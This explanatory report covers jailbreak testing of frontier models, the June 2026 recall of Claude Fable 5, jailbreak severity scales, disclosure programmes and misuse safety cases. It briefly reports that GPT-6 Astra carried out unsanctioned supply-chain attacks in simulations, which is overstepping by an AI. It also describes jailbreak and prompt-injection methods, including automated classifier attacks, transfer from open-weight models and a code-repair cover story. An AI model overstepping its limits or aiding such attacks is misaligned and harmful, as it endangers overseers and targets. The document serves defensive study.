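Attackers can choose which model to use, so the gap between developers' protections matters to everyone. If Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is capable enough for an attacker's purpose, he can get what he needs for less than $300, however much OpenAI and Anthropic spend on their safety stacks.

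The safeguards part of OpenAI's system card for Astra describes jailbreak testing by the four private firms and SecureBio's biology test, but no rounds of misuse testing by the AI Security Institute like those on GPT-5.6. In September 2026 the institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. The finding concerns the model overstepping its authority, so it doesn't show how well the stack resists a malicious user.

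The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a December capability result in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed Zero Energy, the institute's simulated attack on the network of a company with valuable research. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

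The institute ran Zero Energy with the usual safeguards off, so the result can't show how long they would hold. But it does show that a working universal jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra would give someone a far more capable attacker than one for GPT-5.5 would, even if both took six hours to find.

Results for one model don't carry over to its successor. FAR.AI's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be applied to Gemini 4, because Google may have built a quite different stack around the newer model. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5's access tiers counted blocked attempts, not how long a skilled person would take to get around the blocks.

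The table lists the main tests in order.

| Date and tester | Model | Testers' access | Time or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2025, AI Security Institute | Unnamed, older | Not published | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak in biology |
| By December 2025, AI Security Institute | Unnamed, six months newer | Not published | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak in biology |
| April 2026, AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 | Not given in the system card | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak in cybersecurity |
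| July 2026, AI Security Institute | GPT-5.6 | Grey-box | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity in every round |
| July 2026, FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same conditions for all models | Under $300 each | Reliable jailbreaks |
| July 2026, FAR.AI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Same conditions for all models | Not broken | Held |
| September 2026, four private firms | GPT-6 Astra | Grey-box | Hours not published | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

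The dates are those of publication, and the testing took place earlier.

### How much inside access helps

The main objection to the institute's results on GPT-5.6 is that an outsider would have needed longer. The institute's testers had grey-box access similar to the private firms', and they also knew the exact wording of the policy that the monitor applies.

In earlier work on biology, the institute had even more help. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased prototypes of safeguards and versions of the model without some of its guardrails. It also switched off certain protections and enforcement during testing so they could examine one part of the system at a time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* similarly describes how the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers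 on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment.

Davies replies that people could find such jailbreaks without inside access, but more slowly, and nobody knows by what factor. Both sides agree that access speeds up the work, but they disagree about whether the speedup is large enough to make the institute's results unrepresentative.

If a tester with inside access needs six hours to find a jailbreak, an outsider who needs ten times as long will spend 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work. An outsider who needs a hundred times as long will spend 600 hours, or about 15 weeks. A mid-tier state or a large criminal group could fund either effort. A moderately skilled person who wants to break into poorly protected devices might work for a week and a half but would probably give up long before 15 weeks.

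Bans would lengthen the delay further if the outsider had to keep replacing accounts, though less for someone with a supply of stolen keys.

A developer could measure the factor for one of its own models by giving two equally skilled teams the same task and comparing their times. One team would have inside access, and the other would use ordinary accounts that the developer bans under its usual rules. The result would be a measurement rather than a guess, though it would apply only to that stack.

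Some attacks need no inside access. The ten-minute jailbreak in the trends report used a vulnerability that anyone could have looked up. Attacks don't always need many hours of expert work either. In February 2026 the institute reported that an automated search had defeated deployed classifiers for a few hundred dollars. At AAAI 2026, an AI research conference, researchers reported that an attack aimed at each layer in turn had defeated a layered pipeline of safeguards.

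Attackers can also reduce the effort per person by sharing jailbreaks. If one person spends 600 hours finding a universal jailbreak and passes it to 99 others, the group has spent an average of six hours per member, and the other 99 need no skill at finding jailbreaks. Sharing makes the developer more likely to hear of the jailbreak and block it, so the benefit may not last. An attacker who keeps it to himself can use it for longer but has to do all the work of finding it.

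### A public contest against agents

There are few expert testers, and their results can depend on one good idea. In 2025 Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute organised a much larger test, a public contest to attack AI agents. Zou and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

The contest had 22 agents built on frontier models and 44 scenarios modelled on real uses. Each scenario had rules, and participants tried to make the agent break them, for example by opening data without authorisation or carrying out an illicit financial transaction. Participants attacked either directly, acting as the user, or through prompt injections.

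Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3.3%, succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the 1.8 million must include many that had little chance of working. So Zou and colleagues also collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. At one attempt a minute, even 100 attempts would take less than two hours.

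Attacks that worked on one model often worked on other models and other tasks. This makes account bans less of a deterrent, because an attacker can do much of the trial and error on a model that nobody monitors. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a researcher describes jailbreaks carrying over from small open-weight models to frontier systems.

Models' general ability was only weakly related to how well they resisted attacks. The AI Security Institute compared models' resistance to a selection of the contest's attacks with their scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

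The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its other defences stay the same, because the model may be able to interpret material that an older, weaker monitor can't. The comparison covers a limited number of models and only the contest's attacks, so its exact figures are less reliable than its evidence against relying on capability alone.

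The contest is also weaker evidence about severe misuse than its size suggests. Many of its rules were ordinary business rules, and getting a model to break one is very different from getting its help with a weapon. The models tested are also old now. Gray Swan has since run newer models against 1,810 selected attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests. They cover only prompt injection, so they show progress against hijacking but not against malicious users.

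### What hours and dollars measure

All of these tests measure how much extra time or money skilled attackers need to get past safeguards. Estimating how much harm the safeguards prevent requires knowing several other things.

First, the answers an attacker gets may not be useful. The institute warns that its success rates measure whether a model complies, not whether the information is correct or whether a novice could apply it. In biology, someone with every prohibited answer would still have to do the laboratory work. In cybersecurity, an agent can do more of the job itself, but it still has to beat the target's defences. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the institute's simulated networks didn't yet include active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had no human defence team either.

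It also matters what else the attacker could have used. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks that takes this into account. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains, raters give each jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

- capability gain, meaning how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere
- capability scope, meaning how many kinds of attack it works for
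- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

The first two describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the others describe how likely people are to find and use it. Capability gain matters most and sets upper and lower limits on the overall rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic would score zero for gain if it did no better than the services criminals already sell for that purpose, and it would still score zero if someone had found it in five minutes.

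The hours in the institute's tests correspond to ease of discovery, one of the four scores in the Forum's draft. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks would presumably also score high for capability gain, because the model seemed to keep its abilities. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. The draft's baseline will also rise as better tools become freely available, so a jailbreak that adds a lot in 2026 may add nothing by 2028.

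The institute also argues that delay is worthwhile. The cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen fast, so a dangerous capability that only a few companies can offer today will later be available from models with weak safeguards or none. In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models can't prevent this spread, but they can give defenders time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer", similar to OpenAI's "defender's window". The delay prevents harm only if defenders use it to fix their systems.

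Finally, the tests don't show how real attackers respond to the added time. Seven hours may put off someone acting on impulse, but a group with five full-time staff has about 800 working hours a month and would hardly notice. To estimate the harm prevented, researchers would need to know how many people tried to misuse a model, how many gave up and what the rest managed to do. Developers' records of blocked requests and banned accounts would be a place to start, but they don't show whether a banned user gave up or moved to another company's model.

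## Repairing safeguards after release, with the case of Claude Fable 5

A safety stack can withstand weeks of testing and still fail in its first days of public use. The developer then has to repair the safeguards on a model people already depend on, while attackers may be exploiting the flaw.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain cover story gets a hosted model to write the exploit the payroll thief wanted. A careful repair would go like this:

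1. The researcher reports the jailbreak. Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, so a screenshot of the exploit wouldn't do.
2. The developer reproduces the jailbreak on the current stack, more than once, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.
3. It grades the severity. An exploit that anyone could download is less urgent than one that no other tool can write.
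4. It blocks the cover story and its variants, usually by training a classifier or the model on many versions. A block that recognises only the reported wording fails as soon as someone rephrases it.
5. It measures over-refusal again, for example on requests from administrators who maintain payroll software.
6. It tells other developers whose models may have the same weakness, and later the public. Security researchers traditionally kept software flaws private for a few months while the maker fixed them.

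With Claude Fable 5, the US government acted before anyone had agreed on how serious the jailbreak was.

### The release and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch.

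According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it larger than in any earlier launch. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100 (the numbers are invented). An exploit for a stranger's payroll server scores 90, a scan of public web servers scores 40, and a repair to a login page scores 15. Blocking everything above 50 stops only the exploit, while lowering the threshold to 30 stops the scan too.

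The lower threshold annoys people with good reasons to scan, but it makes jailbreaks less useful. A disguise that takes 45 points off the exploit's score gets it past a threshold of 50 but not 30. A weaker disguise might get the scan through, but the attacker would gain only a scan. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more serious and unlocks one dangerous behaviour.

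Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and exploit development. They also block a large share of low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. They are meant to allow benign work, such as debugging and secure coding, but the safety margin leads them to block some of it.

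### The recall

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

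On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic and Kahn (2026), writing for Fortune, both confirm that the report behind the directive came from Amazon researchers. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* adds that Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside investor, took the report to the Commerce Department instead of to Anthropic. Anthropic does not say how the government learned of the report, only that it became aware of it.

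The fullest description of the experiment comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the paper privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code that they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

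Anthropic describes the same output as a number of identified vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two descriptions are probably compatible. A test of a patch often has to trigger the original flaw to check that it no longer causes harm, so running the test on an unpatched copy demonstrates the attack.

Anthropic then gave the tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

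This is good evidence that the output in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the flaws were easy enough for Haiku to exploit, the experiment couldn't show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't say whether it tried the technique on harder code.

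### Whether the finding justified a recall

Anthropic says the directive gave no details of the national security concern and that officials gave only verbal evidence, so outsiders have to infer the government's reasoning.

Officials had a serious case for cutting off access. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 offered the same model to the public, with only the safeguards keeping those abilities out of reach. Outsiders got past one of them within three days. Officials couldn't yet know how far the weakness extended, and they could restore access later but couldn't undo an attack on a power grid. On that view, such a model should stay with vetted users until nobody can get round its safeguards.

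If officials did hold that standard, they soon accepted less, lifting the controls while Anthropic was still saying that no model can be fully robust. Senator Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, asked whether objective national security concerns had driven the decision, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

Anthropic argued that a recall should depend on what a jailbreak lets someone do. All safeguards in the industry have narrow gaps, so in its view a rule that any gap justifies a recall would stop every developer from releasing new models. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

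Moussouris went further and argued that there was nothing to repair. In her view, the requests worked because they were defensive, and a developer can't remove the ability to fix bugs and test patches without making the model worse for defenders. She expected foreign and open-weight models, which US export controls don't cover, to match Fable 5 within months. Attackers would switch to those models, and the defenders who had relied on Fable 5 would lose it.

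She also had a precedent in the rules on "intrusion software" added in 2013 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The rules were so broad that they covered sharing information about flaws and attacks. Moussouris was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris writes that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper, so their support reflects how much they value the model for defence rather than a check of the finding.

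A mathematical proof offers some support for the claim that every model can be jailbroken. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proof, by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards institute, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof shows that a successful prompt always exists, but not that it is easy to find.

The recall looks hard to justify based on the output in Amazon's report. A short pause to find out whether the technique could produce more than that would have been easier to defend, but the directive shut off the model before the investigation.

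### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and officials had no common measure of jailbreak severity, so after the recall Anthropic drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Its four criteria nearly match those in the Frontier Model Forum's later draft.

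Capability gain again counts only what attackers can't already get elsewhere. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if it produces expert-level output or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out what works. If the gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Breadth corresponds to the Forum's scope, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponisation measures how much work and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into an attack. For discoverability, a technique that is already public gets the full score. A technique scores 0 if it took months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

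Adding the four scores gives a minimum level. Assessors can't lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak.

The table shows how these rules apply to two cases. The first is Amazon's finding, assessed using Anthropic's evidence. The second is a prompt that anyone can copy from the internet to switch off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic rates such a prompt CJS-4.

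| Criterion | Amazon's finding (narrow) | Public prompt (universal) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, since weaker models produce the same output | High, if the model can do expert-level work |
| Breadth | Several flaws, but one kind of task | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Simple wording, then several manual steps | Copy and paste |
| Discoverability | High, because the press described it | High |
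| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Amazon's finding would score well above zero on the last three criteria, so its grade depends entirely on capability gain. An official who suspected that the technique also worked on harder flaws could reject the score of zero for capability gain, and settling that disagreement would require more testing.

To show how grades fall as other tools improve, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell before then would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw. Grading jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for measuring added risk, but it means that one developer's weak safeguards can lower the grade of jailbreaks of another developer's models.

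Resilient Cyber compares the scale with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. CVSS gave companies a common way to describe severity, but many used it to decide what to fix first, although it doesn't account for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The newsletter expects a similar problem with this scale, since a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is far less dangerous than one of an agent with access to live systems. This difference matters most when a stranger hijacks someone else's agent, because a malicious user choosing his own can pick the most powerful one he can get.

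Its other objection is that the companies drafting the scale also sell the models the scale will be used to grade. It argues that an independent body, such as the software security non-profit OWASP, would be preferable. Its author helped found OWASP's rival scoring project.

### The fix and what it cost

To repair the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic published no figure for variants of the technique. CAISI, the American testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

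When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. The fix therefore doesn't keep the output in Amazon's report away from attackers. It protects against the use of the same technique to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find, which the report didn't demonstrate.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Moussouris had predicted this increase. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She also worries that other American developers will make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

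Anthropic also made commitments to the government alongside the repair. Before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary industry standard. Early access might not have caught Amazon's technique, since government testers had already attacked Fable 5 before its release.

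### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A team monitors the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

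Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this programme unusually open (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, 2026). Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other developers. But Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It has warned that without reporting channels that pay well, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

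Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic doesn't let them reveal even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Secrecy is sensible before a fix, when publication would help attackers. After a fix, it mainly keeps the public from learning how often the safeguards fail, and it may stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

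Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it elicited step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and the government at the same time, and publish statistics once the fixes are in place. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to take part.

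A better reporting form probably wouldn't have prevented the June recall. Amazon invests in Anthropic and works with it on security, so its researchers could surely have reached someone there. A clearinghouse might have helped more, because Anthropic and the government would have received the same evidence and grade at the same time.

### Since the return

Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding work than before. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked it for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifier sent the request to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's overall score on one outside benchmark fell by about 10 points from June. A single benchmark is weak evidence, and the drop can't be attributed to the classifier without a count of the tasks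 that went to Opus.

Anthropic later changed the biology safeguards and says this substantially reduced false positives. The current model is Fable 5.2, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the safeguards still send many biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models. Cybersecurity queries usually still go to Opus 4.8. Besides its programme for security teams, Anthropic has a verification programme for life scientists whose work the safeguards hinder.

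Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. A well-known jailbreaker claims to have broken the model, but Resilient Cyber treats the claim as unconfirmed. FAR.AI's attacks on Fable 5 failed in late July. This is a good record for such a heavily scrutinized model, but it covers only the first weeks after release, and Anthropic has since replaced the model twice.

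## Judging whether the protections are sufficient

Fable 5's safeguards have a good public record, but a record of failed attacks doesn't show how much risk remains. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs a claim about the remaining risk, the evidence for that claim, and the conditions under which the claim would stop being true. A safety case brings these together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers did.

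A safety case does more than list an agent's safeguards, such as refusal training, monitors and account bans. In it, a developer might claim that unskilled users of the agent will cause less than a stated amount of extra damage each year. The developer would support the claim with test results and state that the claim lapses if anyone finds a universal jailbreak in under a month.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is tolerable. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help with serious harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model is capable and relies on the safeguards. OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so it can't make an inability case there.

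### From red-teaming to expected harm

The most detailed published control case for misuse is a worked example about an imaginary developer, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). Its attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if he spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer then works from test results to expected harm:

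1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to ask.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long they take. It scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Banning the testers would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks, so it only tells them when they would have lost an account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new one.
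4. The developer puts the total into an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI model adds.

The test results are useful only if the testers are at least as skilled as real attackers and try as hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of beating safeguards and paying them a bonus if they succeed. The testers shouldn't own shares in the developer, since someone who profits from a launch has a reason not to beat the safeguards.

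The uplift model compares a world with the AI model and a world without it:

added harm = a × D × (P_safeguarded − P_none)

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from each success, and each *P* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Safeguards lower that chance by costing the attacker time. If *r* requests take time *r/Q* on an unguarded model, and getting past the safeguards for them takes a further *E(r)*, then:

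p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, if an attacker needs a week to make ten requests and three more weeks to evade the protections, he gets as far in four weeks as he would have in one without them. Some attackers will give up before then, so the developer also has to estimate how long people will keep trying.

### The calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 novices a year make an attempt and that each success causes $1 billion of damage. Each month of work brings a 0.2% chance of success without the AI model and a 1% chance with a model that has no safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes two months, after which the same jailbreak works for everything. To keep the example realistic, anyone who would do better without the model can work without it, which the published equations don't allow.

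| Time the novice will spend | Novices | Success without the model | Success with the unguarded model | Success with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 15 | 0.6% | 3% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5 | 2.4% | 12% | 10% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.37 | 1.85 | 0.81 |

The unguarded model would add 1.48 successes a year (1.85 − 0.37), or $1.48 billion of damage. The safeguarded model would add 0.44, or $440 million. The five most persistent novices account for most of that, because a two-month delay takes up only a sixth of their year. If the developer had set its limit at $500 million, it could release the safeguarded model.

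The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| No change | $440 million |
| The jailbreak takes one month to find | $640 million |
| Ten novices will spend a year, and 75 will spend a month | $820 million |
| Twice as many attempts, or twice the damage from each | $880 million |
| The model gives a 2% chance of success per month | $1.09 billion |
| The jailbreak takes six hours to find | $1.44 billion |

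Of the inputs varied by doubling or halving, the model's capability affects the result most. A developer therefore can't reuse one model's safety case for a more capable successor, even if the safeguards are just as hard to beat.

The time needed to find a jailbreak can change by much more than a factor of two. If one person publishes a working jailbreak, everyone else needs almost no time to find one. In this example, the added harm exceeds the $500 million limit once a jailbreak takes less than about 1.7 months to find.

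At 100 attempts a year, though, weak safeguards can't push the added harm above $1.48 billion, because the model would add that much with no safeguards at all. The number of attempts and the damage have no such ceiling, and red-teaming can't measure either. With the same red-team results, the estimate is $44 million for ten attempts a year and $4.4 billion for 1,000.

### When the claim stops holding

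Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer keep testing after release, because many more people are looking for jailbreaks by then. Testers can search the internet for new jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as an attacker would. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

A simulation tested whether a month is fast enough by having a universal jailbreak appear suddenly after release. The risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to use what they had gained. The month is a placeholder for the time a developer would actually need.

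This timetable suits long projects such as making a biological weapon, but not a break-in that takes only hours, like the one Anthropic attributes to suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also expect difficulty where there are many routes to harm, because no set of test requests can represent them all. Both problems are worse in cybersecurity than in biology.

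The example was also written for an assistant that answers questions. It assumes that a novice gains nothing from more than a fixed number of requests a day, and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Neither assumption holds for an agent that attacks a thousand devices overnight. A safety case for agents would need to count targets and tool calls as well as hours.

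Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose cautious values for these inputs, but if it does so too often, it will raise alarms about models that are safe enough to release.

The AI Security Institute, which helped write the example, adds in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that a developer could instead rely on society's ability to withstand misuse, for example after operators have hardened critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, that would lower the chance that misuse succeeds or the damage if it does, without making the safeguards harder to beat.

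### Who decides what is enough

The institute's guidance on evaluating safeguards has five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The list should include system safeguards, such as a monitor that blocks the payroll thief's exploit; access safeguards, such as an identity check that keeps him from opening an account; and maintenance safeguards, such as a process for finding and fixing new jailbreaks.

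The AI Security Institute sees value in showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. But developers can base the requirements on their own policies, so a developer with low standards could follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a system rated High. The phrase sets no numerical threshold, so people inside the company have to judge what counts as sufficient.

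On 29 September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. The statement covers only reinforcement learning, for which it sets out alignment, containment and monitoring practices. It doesn't cover deployment, so it doesn't specify what evidence would show that a released model is safe enough from misuse.

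In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough but thought that fully carrying it out would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and said a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to the public.

OpenAI has since proposed a standard for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal does not specify who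 would enforce the limits.

### What developers disclose

An outsider could check the safety cases of OpenAI and Anthropic most thoroughly. OpenAI's system cards give refusal scores, the recall of its monitors, and jailbreak results with blocking on and off. They leave out the monitors' precision and the number of attempts behind the 0% success rate for the best GPT-5.6 jailbreak.

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its classifiers' breaches, costs and refusals, but mostly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model than the ones it now sells. It has not published a false-alarm rate for the classifier that allowed Fable 5 to return.

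METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the published policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These policies describe what the companies intend to do, so judging whether the protections are sufficient also requires test results. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary on biology safeguards, says OpenAI and especially Anthropic have provided decent evidence of robustness, though not a full safety case. It found that Google DeepMind's report gave almost no information about its classifiers. The commentary is undated and may not describe Google's latest models.

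For Google and xAI, a judge can also turn to outside evidence, such as FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

GovAI's August 2026 review covers five practices: filtering pre-training data, safety training afterwards, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. It examines how frontier developers use each one, the empirical evidence on it, and its limitations. It treats evaluations as a form of governance because their results shape both the conditions of release and the design of the other safeguards.

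The evidence on some of these practices is still changing. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues regarded the effectiveness of data filtering as an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says emerging research shows that data filtering can build strong safeguards into a model, but that the experiments are expensive, slow and prone to error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence of how well safeguards in general work across the many ways people use AI in practice, though this is the evidence a safety case most needs.

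The other survey, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. According to the index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of all 30 agents, 25 had no disclosed internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing.

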